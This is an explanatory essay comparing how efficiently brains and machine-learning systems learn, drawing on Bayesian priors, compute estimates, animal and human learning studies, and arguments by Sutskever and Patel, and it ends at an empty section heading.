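# How efficient the brain's learning algorithms are compared with machine learning

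## What a learning algorithm is and how its efficiency is measured

Brains and machine-learning systems both improve at tasks through experience, and researchers in neuroscience, psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) have long compared the two. People learn to drive, program and do mathematics from far less experience than machines need. But cheap software beats every human player at chess, language models predict the next word of a text better than people do, and a pocket calculator, which learns nothing, outdoes anyone at arithmetic. These comparisons don't directly show whether the brain learns better or worse than machines, because performance on a task depends on much more than the method of learning.

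A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that turns experience into changed behaviour. In a brain it consists largely of the rules by which connections between nerve cells (synapses) grow stronger or weaker, and in a machine it is a program that adjusts stored numbers. A learner's test score after learning depends on its algorithm, the experience it received, the amount of computation it used and its *prior*. The prior is everything that makes the learner favour some conclusions before it sees the task's data, whether inherited, built in by designers or acquired earlier.

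The number of hours a learner needs does not by itself show how efficient its learning algorithm is. A seventeen-year-old who passes a driving test after forty hours at the wheel has also spent seventeen years seeing, moving and watching other people, with a visual system that developed largely to an inherited plan. An instructor chose her lessons and corrected her mistakes as they happened. Her brain was computing throughout, and nobody has directly measured how much. A self-driving system that needs a thousand times as many hours might have a worse learning algorithm, but the difference could also come from a weaker prior, poorer lessons or less computation per hour of driving.

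Two learners that use the same algorithm can need very different amounts of data if their priors differ. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and two learners watch it being tossed. Both follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, so each is an *ideal learner*, one that draws from the data everything that its prior and the data allow. (A real learner's statistical efficiency is the number of observations an ideal learner needs divided by the number the real one needs for the same result.) Each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, since a two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time. A learner who starts at even odds leans towards the two-headed coin after one head. A learner who starts at odds of 1 to 99 needs seven heads, because six doublings give 64 to 99 and seven give 128 to 99. This sevenfold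 difference comes entirely from the prior. The quicker learner isn't always better off, because if the coin is fair, the learner who started at even odds will be wrong after the first toss half the time.

What counts as a learner's prior depends on when measurement begins. When a language model learns a new task from five examples, all the text it processed beforehand is part of its prior. If measurement begins at the start of training instead, the same text counts as experience. Similarly, what a person learned in childhood is part of the prior when measuring their learning in a driving course, but counts as experience when measuring from birth.

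### How artificial networks learn

Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are large mathematical functions built from layers of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weights, or parameters, hold what the network has learned and correspond roughly to the synapses of a brain. Engineers choose the layout of units and connections before training. This layout is part of the prior because it makes some patterns easier to learn than others.

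Backpropagation is the standard method of computing how each weight should change to reduce the error. The program runs an example through the network and compares the output with the correct answer to get an error E. It then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find the slope ∂E/∂w for every weight w, which is the rate at which the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight then moves a small step against its slope, from w to w − η ∂E/∂w, where the small positive number η sets the step size. Training repeats this over many examples. Davidson and Houlden (2025) contrast this with the brain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper on how fast AI might improve once AI systems do the research. Backpropagation carries information through the entire network, whereas a synapse changes according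 to what happens near it. A rule that changes a connection using only signals available at that connection is called a *local learning rule*, and biology seems to require one.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training on broad data, before developers adapt a model to particular tasks. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and backpropagation adjusts the model's weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki similarly describes AI development as building a large computer, training a predictor on a large unstructured dataset, and then using prompting, further training on chosen examples, or training by reward to draw out what the predictor can do. OpenAI tracks the quality of pretraining by perplexity on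 text held back from training. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

### Sample, compute and energy efficiency

*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. *Compute efficiency* is how little computation it needs to reach that level, and *energy efficiency* is how little energy it needs. In each case, the level has to be set in advance, or a learner could look efficient by stopping early.

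Which of two programs learns more efficiently can depend on whether we measure examples, computation or energy. Suppose that two programs learn to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones in photographs, and that both reach 95% accuracy. Program A goes over 100 photographs 1,000 times each, making 100,000 updates to its weights. Program B goes over 10,000 photographs once each, making 10,000 updates of the same size. A is a hundred times more sample efficient, and B is ten times more compute efficient. If A runs on a chip that uses a twentieth as much energy per update as B's, its training uses half as much energy as B's, even though it does ten times as much computation.

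The human brain may resemble program A. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, a column on a neuroscience news site, notes that state-of-the-art models consume many orders of magnitude more data than a toddler needs to learn to speak. Davidson and Houlden suggest that the brain may use more computation to learn from less data. Their argument rests on a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. Within limits, a bigger network can make up for having fewer examples, but it needs more computation to process each one. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a well-known one for language models, the recommended ratio is about 20 tokens of data for each parameter. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and receives about 1 billion data points, one per second for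 thirty years. That comes to one data point for every 100,000 synapses. If the Chinchilla law held for brains, they calculate, a smaller network with much more experience could match the brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less training computation.

A network that is oversized for the amount of data it receives would suit an animal that cannot spend thousands of years learning. But the calculation depends on uncertain assumptions. Davidson and Houlden themselves warn that the brain's architecture may follow a completely different law, and their final estimate allows for a saving as small as tenfold. The figure of one data point per second is also uncertain, since a second of vision carries far more information than a word of text.

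Energy use is the weakest guide to a learning algorithm's efficiency because it depends so heavily on the hardware. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* compares the brain's roughly 10 watts with about 300 for a graphics processor (the usual chip for running neural networks) of similar throughput. According to a column in The Transmitter, a live conversation with a model such as ChatGPT takes at least 100 times the power of an entire brain. The column attributes the brain's advantage mainly to its signalling, because neurons in the cortex fire only about once every ten seconds and the brain tolerates noise that would ruin a digital computation. These are features of the hardware, and an engineer could run the same learning algorithm on more or less energy-efficient chips. The hundredfold figure also covers only the use of a trained model and excludes the energy used in training.

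### One human lifetime in FLOP

Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on a computer. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 1e24 FLOP. They assume that the brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP every second and learns for 30 years, or about 1e9 seconds.

Nobody has measured the brain's rate of computation. The usual source for an estimate is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy based on four methods of estimation and conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 1e21 is needed at under 10%. These are judgements about what would be enough to match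 the brain's performance, so they don't establish how much computation the brain actually does, or how much of it goes into learning rather than seeing, walking and staying upright.

The research institute Epoch AI lists the training of xAI's model Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP, or 500 times the human figure. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1e25 FLOP according to Epoch AI's table of large models, or about 20 times the human figure. Many of the numbers in that table are inferred. If developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates training computation from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose training computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gives no number for some well-known models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Grok 4's training run may not be the largest.

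The ratio of 500 compares two amounts of compute, but it does not measure compute efficiency, because Grok 4 and an adult human do not reach the same level at the same tasks. Both totals also leave out what went into designing the learner. Epoch AI's "training compute" covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it, and the human total omits the natural selection that produced the brain.

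### Two gaps

Debates about brains and machines often conflate two quantities. The *machine-to-brain gap* is how far today's machine learning falls short of human learning on a stated measure. The *room above the brain* is how much better than the brain some possible algorithm could learn, also on a stated measure. The size of the first does not determine the size of the second. If machines need 1,000 times as much experience as people to acquire some skill, the brain might already learn as well as anything can, or a perfect learner might need only a thousandth of the experience that people need.

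The one exception is when a machine overtakes the brain on some measure and its lead does not come from a better prior, better lessons or more computation. This would show that a learning algorithm can be more efficient than the brain's on that measure, by at least the size of the machine's lead.

Davidson and Houlden separately estimate how far machine learning falls short of human learning and how far human learning falls short of what they call the effective limits of software. They assume that an AI system able to fully automate AI research would take 1e28 FLOP to train and would then do as much useful work per FLOP as a human expert. On these assumptions, they estimate that human learning is about 10,000 times more compute-efficient than machine learning, with a range from 100 to a million. They put the further gap between human learning and the effective limits at between 10,000 and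 10 billion times, and admit that this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. Part of this further gap comes from better data, which is a difference in experience rather than in the learning algorithm.

Progress in machine learning does not show how far away the limit is either. On OpenAI's main evaluation text, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since gone below 0.8. No learner can be expected to reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. Mint's *Explained*, a newspaper's summary of Pachocki's proposal, includes his caveat that OpenAI does not know how low the score can go.

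### Selection and lifetime learning

Whether to expect that learning algorithms could be much more efficient than the brain's depends partly on the process that produced the brain, which works at two levels. Over generations, natural selection shaped the brain's learning algorithm and the inherited part of its prior, because animals whose brains served them better left more offspring, who inherited the genes for building such brains. Within one life, experience supplies the rest of the prior. Machine learning works in a roughly similar way. Engineers try out network designs and training methods and keep the ones that work, and then training sets the weights.

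A column in The Transmitter attributes the ease with which animals navigate the world to 500 million years of evolution. The genome passes on evolved solutions through what the column calls a "genomic bottleneck". It directs the growth of circuits that can carry out complex tasks by instinct, without vast amounts of experience. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the human genome contains at most about 1e9 bits of information, which is at most about one bit per 100,000 synapses, given their figure of 1e14 synapses. A genome of that size cannot specify the strength of each synapse, but it has room for a general wiring plan, a set of instincts and the rules by which connections change.

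Natural selection can only favour traits that improve reproduction. A brain variant that made its owner brilliant at long division would have had no advantage in a population without written numbers, and it would have been a handicap if it needed more food. The brain also had to run on the energy available at the time. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than the clock of a modern chip, and *Brain Efficiency* gives energy use as the likely reason. Cannell estimates that a machine equivalent to the brain but running at megahertz speeds would draw around 10 kilowatts, roughly a hundred times what a whole human body uses. A data centre could easily supply that much power, but a forager could not have found enough food to do so. Selection also has no foresight and can only choose among the variants that happen to arise. Davidson and Houlden give the example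 of a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up again, ending right next to where it started.

An *unselected task* is one that natural selection did not act on because our ancestors never faced it. Chess, long division, driving and programming are all unselected, so the term covers some tasks that people learn quickly and some at which machines far outperform them. The faculties people use for these tasks may still be products of selection. A chess player relies on eyesight, memory and some ability to plan ahead, all of which were useful long before chess existed. How well these faculties suit a new task is partly a matter of luck.

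## Why poor human results on unselected tasks say little about the brain's algorithm

People do much worse than machines at arithmetic, chess and next-word prediction, but this may be because human brains weren't selected for these tasks rather than because they learn badly. In *How good are humans at mathematics?*, Jacobs comes close to concluding that the brain learns badly when he argues that humans are "incredibly stupid" and worse still at mathematics. But he also grants that selection for mathematical ability was very low, and that people with the same brains would be much better at mathematics if their ancestors had needed it to survive. If he is right, poor results in mathematics don't measure how well brains learn in general.

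The tempting argument assumes that a good learning algorithm would have turned the person's experience into a good performance. That is false, because even an ideal learner can perform poorly after plenty of experience, for at least four reasons:

- Its prior may favour the wrong conclusions.
- It may be pursuing some goal other than the tester's score.
- It may devote little of its computation to the task.
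- What it has learned may not reach the response that the tester records.

The goal matters because a brain adjusts itself towards what it finds rewarding, which may have little to do with the test. In Scientific American's *Primal Brain in the Modern Classroom*, the psychologist David Geary cites a 2003 study in which students were least happy doing homework, listening to lectures and doing mathematics, and happiest talking with friends. Students in an hour-long algebra lesson may therefore spend much less than an hour learning algebra.

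People can apply very little of the brain's computation to some tasks, such as mental arithmetic. Multiplying 47 by 86 takes four one-digit multiplications and a few additions. Carlsmith thought 1e15 FLOP per second was probably enough to match the brain. If the brain does the equivalent of that, someone who finds the answer in ten seconds has used the equivalent of 1e16 operations. Almost none of them can have been part of the multiplication itself, and people can't reassign the parts of the brain that handle vision or balance to arithmetic.

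People can also know more than their answers show. Geary notes that adults and even preschool children can often describe the path of a thrown ball correctly. But when asked to explain it, most people wrongly say that some force keeps pushing the ball forward after it leaves the hand. A written physics test would miss what they know about where the ball will go.

### Two ideal learners and a biased coin

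In the earlier example of a possibly two-headed coin, a sceptical prior cost the learner only six extra tosses. A prior can cost far more when it resembles a long record of past experience. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and two people, Ann and Ben, try to estimate its chance of heads. Both update by Bayes' rule. Their priors are Beta distributions, a standard family for describing beliefs about an unknown probability. A learner with a Beta(a, b) prior begins with the estimate a/(a + b), and after h heads in n tosses the estimate becomes

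(a + h)/(a + b + n).

A Beta(a, b) prior acts like a + b earlier tosses, of which a came up heads. Ann starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Ben starts from Beta(50, 50), which acts like 50 earlier heads and 50 earlier tails.

The expected number of heads in n tosses is 0.9n. Ann's expected estimate reaches 0.8 when (1 + 0.9n)/(2 + n) = 0.8, which gives n = 6. Ben's reaches 0.8 when (50 + 0.9n)/(100 + n) = 0.8, which gives n = 300. Ben needs fifty times as many tosses, even though he and Ann use the same rule, which is the best possible one for both of them. An observer who wrongly assumed that Ben shared Ann's prior would calculate his statistical efficiency as 6/300, or 2%, when it is 100%.

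Ben does better if the coin is fair. Both learners then begin with the correct estimate of 0.5, and chance runs of heads or tails push them away from it. After six tosses, Ann's typical error (the standard deviation of her estimate) is about 0.15, and Ben's is about 0.012. More than one time in five, Ann sees at least five heads or at least five tails, which moves her estimate to at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. Ben's estimate always stays between 0.47 and 0.53. Ann would need about 1,870 tosses to get her typical error as low as Ben's is after six.

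Real coins are nearly all close to fair, so an animal whose ancestors often had to judge coins would benefit from inheriting Ben's prior. But it would look like a very poor learner in a laboratory that used only biased coins.

### Fast and slow learning in the same animal

Mice learn some tasks thousands of times faster than others. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues opened a tunnel from a mouse's cage into a dark maze and left the animal alone overnight. The path to each of the maze's 64 dead ends branched six times, and one dead end had a port that gave a drop of water. Ten of the twenty mice were thirsty, and all ten found the port within 2,000 seconds. After about ten drinks, they could run to it efficiently, which takes six correct choices in a row with three options each time.

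In a common laboratory task, a mouse sees a light on the left or right of a screen and has to turn a small steering wheel to match. Mice stop improving after about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks, and even then they get only about 85% right. Rosenberg and colleagues compare this task with the maze in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The route to the water in the maze contains 6 × log₂3, or about 9.5 bits, and the steering-wheel rule contains at most one. By their count, a mouse learns about one bit per reward in the maze and one bit per 5,000 rewards at the wheel.

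Counting only rewards makes learning in the maze look more efficient than it is, because a mouse there makes about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour and can also learn from the unrewarded ones. Modelling in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) suggests that mice do much of their learning before the first reward, as they build a model of the maze. If we count decisions instead, the mice learned roughly 10 bits in 2,000 decisions in the maze and less than one bit in 10,000 at the wheel, which is still at least fifty times as much per decision in the maze.

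*Learning, fast and slow* (Meister, 2022), a review by a researcher on both maze studies, gathers similar comparisons across species, including people. The figures are rough but span about four orders of magnitude.

| Learner and task | Information learned | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rat or mouse: fear a signal that came with a shock | 1 bit | 1 shock |
| Cat: escape from a puzzle box | about 8 bits | 5–20 successes |
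| Child: attach a name to one of 26 animals | 4.7 bits | a few encounters |
| Mouse: turn a wheel towards a light | under 1 bit | about 10,000 trials |
| Rat: tap twice, 0.7 seconds apart | about 0.55 bits | about 14,000 trials |
| Golfer: land an approach shot near the hole | about 11 bits | about 180,000 shots |

Task complexity cannot explain this pattern, since some of the simplest tasks are among the slowest to learn. Mazes are also not always easy for mice. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, 14 mice took 3 to 18 days to settle on the best route through a maze with blocked passages and several correct paths.

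The mice in Rosenberg and colleagues' maze were probably fast partly because of an inherited prior. They all followed nearly the same turning rules, such as continuing through a junction rather than turning back, and alternating left and right turns. A simulated mouse with only four of these habits and no memory beyond its last move explored about 87% as efficiently as a real mouse, compared with 60% for a simulation that turned at random. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that mice, which burrow, may have rules for moving through tunnels in their genes.

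Food poisoning gives a clearer case. Animals that become violently ill after eating something learn to avoid it after a single experience. They connect the illness with the food's taste much more readily than with lights or sounds, which is known as the Garcia effect. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) explains that, in nature, taste is far more likely to be a clue to the cause of an illness. Animals can make this connection even when hours separate the meal from the illness, although most associations require a gap of seconds or minutes. Psychologists since Martin Seligman have used the term *prepared learning* when an animal learns some associations much more easily than others. A researcher who tested only whether rats could link nausea to a flashing light might conclude that rats hardly learn from illness.

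Meister suggests that a mouse at the steering wheel "simply doesn't believe" what the experimenter wants it to learn. If the mouse considers the rule a thousand times less plausible than a link between a smell and food, he argues, it should demand evidence a thousand times stronger, which could explain why it needs thousands of trials. But an ideal learner wouldn't need thousands of trials if each one gave it much evidence. If every trial doubled the odds in favour of the rule, ten extra trials would overcome a thousandfold disadvantage, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A prior could explain 10,000 trials only if each trial gave very weak evidence or the prior were far stronger than Ben's. With a Beta(a, a) prior, the 90% coin takes 6a tosses, so a learner that needed 10,000 would have to start as if it had already seen more than 3,000.

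Something besides disbelief is therefore probably slowing the mouse. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the animal still wants to explore, and in a box with two options the only way to explore is to give the wrong answer. Meister also points to how the brain represents the task. Synapses strengthen when the cells on both sides fire together. If one cell stands for each stimulus and one for each action, a single pairing strengthens exactly the right synapse, and the animal can learn the link in one trial. If many stimuli share the same cells, each new link interferes with the others. The same rule for changing synapses could therefore produce fast or slow learning depending on the representation, which may be inherited or built up through earlier experience.

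The brain may also have more than one learning algorithm. Meister thinks such a wide range of learning rates points to very different biological mechanisms for fast and slow learning. Zheng and colleagues found that mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, which researchers usually credit with rapid learning, still mastered a complex maze in a few hours. Their learning was delayed, mainly because they explored less efficiently. If the brain has several learning systems, slow learning on a task may reflect only the system that handled it.

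### How practice raised a student's digit span

Digit span is the number of random digits a person can repeat in order after hearing them once, and for most people it is about seven. In the late 1970s, K. Anders Ericsson and William Chase of Carnegie Mellon University trained Steve Faloon, whom Ericsson describes in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as a thoroughly typical undergraduate. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, reports that after more than 230 hours of practice, Faloon's span had risen from 7 digits to 79. On other tests with digits, he matched people with a lifetime of memory training.

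The researchers asked him to describe his thinking after most trials, and did the same with a second student whose span also rose far beyond the normal range. According to *Neural Evidence of Superior Memory*, the students began by rehearsing the digits, and the large gains started when they encoded the digits in groups of three or four. They turned many of the groups into running times, which are much easier to remember than arbitrary digits.

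Before practice, Faloon could recall only seven digits because he lacked a way of getting them into long-term memory, but a tester might have taken seven to be the most his brain could hold from a single hearing. In a longer report, Chase and Ericsson mention similar cases outside the laboratory. Expert telegraphers could lag 15 to 20 words behind an incoming Morse message, and expert mental calculators have digit spans two or three times the normal size as a side effect of their skill. Ericsson and Charness (1994) conclude in *Expert Performance* that practice can get round basic limits on working memory, the small store that holds what people are currently thinking about.

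The experiment shows that an untrained person's score can be less than a tenth of what the same person can reach after training. But it doesn't show that the brain learns efficiently, since 230 hours is a long time to spend learning to repeat 79 digits.

### People against language models at next-word prediction

Language models do nothing but predict the next token during pretraining, a task people almost never practise in itself. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues made what they believed was the first like-for-like comparison of people and models on ordinary web text. Sixty people played an online game in which they guessed the next token of a passage, saw the right answer and then guessed the token after it. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, got 56%. The smallest model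 in the comparison, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, did better than every player.

Practice didn't seem to help. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%. But five hours is far less than Faloon's 230, and tiny compared with the models' training. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, calculates that GPT-3's training text of over 400 billion tokens would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud. A human life lasts less than a million hours, and someone who listened to speech for all of them would hear about 9 billion words, roughly a fortieth as much.

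The game also tested more than prediction, since the players hadn't studied how the models' software divides text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably, but they could not tell whether this was because word fragments confused people or because the filter removed rare names that the models had learned. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly warns that the models may have won partly because they can store more general knowledge.

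A single guess also reveals little about what a person expects. Language models are trained to give good probabilities rather than good guesses, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran another game in which 54 people judged which of two tokens was more likely to be the real one, choosing among eleven confidence levels from 1% to 99%. The human perplexity they estimated from the answers was worse than that of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They acknowledge that some players found the scoring hard to understand, and that the result was probably poor partly because people had difficulty putting numbers on their confidence.

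Studies of reading suggest that people have expectations they don't express in such games. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) analysed over 2.2 million measurements of how long people take to read each word in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*. They found that reading time rises with the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to the word. A fall in probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 slows readers about as much as a fall from certainty to 1 in 100. So readers appear to be sensitive to differences between unlikely words, which they would rarely offer as their best guess.

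Psychologists traditionally measure how predictable a word is by asking people to complete a sentence and counting how many produce it. With around 90 answers per sentence, a word with a 1% chance turns up about once, and a word with a 0.01% chance almost never does. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) found that GPT-2's probabilities predicted people's reading times better than other people's guesses did on four of six measures. When they replaced the model's exact probabilities with a sample of its guesses, as many as the volunteers had given, its predictions got worse. This supports the idea that a sample of this size misses much of what people expect.

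Even so, these hidden expectations may not be as good as a large model's. In Shain and colleagues' study, GPT-2 small matched readers better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters and predicts text more accurately. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) finds the opposite for people's spoken guesses, which larger models match better. Neither measure isolates what the brain knows about the next word. Models have improved greatly since 2022, and it is very unlikely that anyone could now beat them at this game. But a different goal, far more text, more storage for facts and a much more direct way of answering all contribute to their lead, so its size doesn't show how much, if any, comes from a better learning algorithm.

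### Why good results are more informative

A learner with little experience will do poorly if its algorithm, prior, goal, amount of computation or way of responding is bad enough. A poor human result on an unselected task therefore doesn't limit how good the brain's algorithm could be, because the same algorithm might do much better with a different prior or goal. A good result still shows that the algorithm is at least good enough to have produced it from that experience and prior.

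We can trust the lower bound only as far as we know the learner's prior. A third person watching the 90% coin with a Beta(4,1) prior would start with an estimate of 0.8, which already meets the target, so we could not judge from this how well that person learns. The same problem affects tasks that natural selection did act on. Griffiths gives the example of a newborn gazelle, which can run soon after birth because it inherits most of what it needs.

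Unselected tasks are better in this respect, because selection could not have supplied the answers. The brain can still have a useful prior by luck, or because the task resembles an old one, so the best evidence comes from information that no prior could have contained. Mice may inherit good habits for exploring tunnels, but they can't inherit knowledge of which of 64 dead ends has the water. Faloon could prepare a method for remembering digits, but the digits were random. In both cases the brain must have acquired the information during the experiment, and we can compare the amount with what an ideal learner would have acquired.

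### Three objections

Poor results can still count against the brain's algorithm, because researchers can test one at a time whether the prior, the goal or something else about the task explains them. They can offer better rewards, allow more time, train people on related tasks or measure knowledge in a different way, as Nair and Oh did with reading times. They can also take away the benefit of a prior, for example by disguising the familiar objects in a video game, which makes people learn it much more slowly. If people had a suitable prior, strong motivation, plenty of time and a good way to respond, and they still fell far short of an ideal learner, the algorithm would be the most likely cause.

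Some of the proposed tests are weak. Geary predicts that children will be more interested in their friends than in polynomial equations, and that group work will drift into gossip unless a teacher guides it closely. Both predictions are probably true, but many other theories of childhood would make them too. The objection is also right that an untested excuse is not evidence in the brain's favour. If a failure might be due to the prior, we should remain unsure whether the algorithm is good.

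A game of chess measures how well each side plays, but not how much experience each side needed. Losing to machines is therefore weak evidence that people learn chess less efficiently, even though a general learner should be able to master any task with enough practice, and chess masters practise for decades with high motivation and a clear goal. Griffiths points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, had many human lifetimes of simulated play. Some chess programs learn very little. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions.

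Practice can't give a master that kind of search, because the brain's computing capacity is fixed and its cells are slow. People instead learn methods that need little computation. Griffiths illustrates this with the Rubik's cube. Computers can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the shortest solution in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their method fits in a short booklet. A fairer test of learning in chess would limit the program to the number of games a master sees in a lifetime and the amount of computation a person can do per move. If the program still won, and nobody had built chess knowledge into it, differences in computation and experience could not explain the master's loss.

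Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues in *Our limitations and our remote ancestors* that "we did not evolve for it" is usually a lazy explanation. It is easy to invent a story afterwards about why an ability was useful or useless on the savannah. Davis adds that our ancestors did much more than run away from lions, since we inherited number systems, art and language from them. The explanation also often makes wrong predictions. Our ancestors saw a parabola whenever they threw a stone and never came across a magic ring, yet most people would find it easier to remember four volumes of stories about magic rings than a few dozen pages about parabolas.

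Davis is right that the absence of selection doesn't explain why people find mathematics hard, but the argument about learning algorithms doesn't depend on that explanation. It requires only that nobody has shown that people bring a suitable prior, goal and way of responding to the task. Selection never acted on the task, which removes one reason to expect that they do. The magic rings show that people can find an unselected task easy or hard for reasons nobody yet understands, so the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to the quality of the brain's learning algorithm.

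Some of Davis's other examples limit the argument. He lists features of the mind that must have been unhelpful to our ancestors as well, including a small working memory and an unreliable long-term one. People have always relied on memory, so a lack of selection can't explain its faults. They may be trade-offs for some other advantage, such as lower energy use, or real defects in how the brain stores what it learns.

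## The view that people have the better learning algorithm

People learn some tasks well that evolution did not select for, and several AI researchers take this as a sign that the brain has a better learning algorithm than machines do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued for this view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

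### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

Sutskever begins by observing that AI models generalise much worse than people, meaning that what they learn carries over less well to new situations. He describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when told about that one, it brings back the first. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thinks a second student, who practises for 100 hours and also does very well, will probably have the better career.

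His argument about the learning algorithm has four steps:

1. Natural selection may have given people very strong priors for vision, hearing and movement, because their ancestors relied on these for many millions of years.
2. Mathematics and programming are too recent for selection to have supplied priors for them.
3. People still learn mathematics and programming quickly, and what they learn is robust.
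4. People's skill at learning is therefore probably not due to a complicated prior, and they might have "just better machine learning, period".

Sutskever accepts that the first step explains much of how people learn to drive. Teenagers learn in about ten hours, but he thinks he could already recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five.

He gives no figures for the third step. The two students are a thought experiment, and although he adds that he knew someone like the second one as an undergraduate, one gifted student doesn't show how most people learn. Most people study mathematics at school for ten years or more. But the step is probably true if we compare people with machines. A pupil who does 20 exercises on each of 190 school days for 12 years completes about 46,000, whereas AI companies, according to Sutskever, gather every competitive programming problem they can find and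 then generate more.

Sutskever mostly leaves open how people do it. When Patel asked, he said that he had many opinions but that researchers can't currently discuss all their ideas freely. He did suggest that part of the explanation is that people have a good *value function*, an internal estimate of how well things are going. When developers train a model by reward, the model may take thousands of steps before a grader scores its answer, and in the simplest method it learns nothing until then. With a value function, the model could notice after a thousand steps that an approach was failing and immediately learn not to choose it again. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends, and a learner driver can tell how badly she is driving without an instructor.

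The value function creates a problem for the fourth step. Sutskever suggests that evolution hard-coded the way emotions shape it, and that emotions are useful in so many situations because they are simple. If so, evolution may help people learn programming even though selection never acted on programming. His argument makes an inherited prior for programming itself unlikely, but people could still inherit a simple prior that helps with almost everything.

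Sutskever also warns that neurons may do more computation than researchers think. In that case, the brain might need less data partly because it does more computation on each example, as Davidson and Houlden suggested. A machine that copied the brain's method would then need more computing power than people expect.

### Patel's comparison of people and language models

Patel made his own case in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls "close to a million fold" more.

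The estimate of 200 million words is reasonable, since 18 years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words at 2,000 words an hour. But the ratio of a million is higher than his figures allow. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. A model would need 200 trillion tokens to reach a ratio of a million.

Even a correct ratio would not measure sample efficiency, because the model and the teenager, like Grok 4 and an adult, reach different levels of ability. A leading model used some of its extra data to learn more law, medicine and chemistry, in dozens of languages, than any eighteen-year-old knows. But Sutskever says that a fifteen-year-old understands what she knows more deeply and avoids mistakes that models still make. A fair ratio would use the amount of text a model needs to match a teenager on a particular test.

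Patel rejects two other explanations for the difference. One is that children also learn from what they see and hear, but he replies that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. The other is that the brain may be a larger network than today's models, but he argues from the Chinchilla scaling law that size alone could not make up the difference.

Patel's argument about further skills avoids some of these difficulties, because it compares learners that both already have a strong prior. If pretraining does for a model what evolution and childhood do for a person, a pretrained model should need about as little instruction and practice to learn a new skill as an educated adult does. Patel says it needs more. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking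 schemes and to explain their reasoning. There are even job listings for specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a common method of training by reward has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

This is good evidence that current training uses far more data per skill than people do, but weaker evidence about how much data a model needs. Patel himself points out that companies can train very inefficiently and still make a profit, because they spread the cost of each skill over billions of uses, so they have little reason to find out how few experts would be enough. The repeated attempts are also partly computation rather than experience. A student who tries a problem once may think about it for an hour and go through several approaches, which nobody counts as separate attempts. If we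 count only the problems and marks that the learner receives, the gap is smaller than if we count every attempt, although the experts' examples still count in full.

### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

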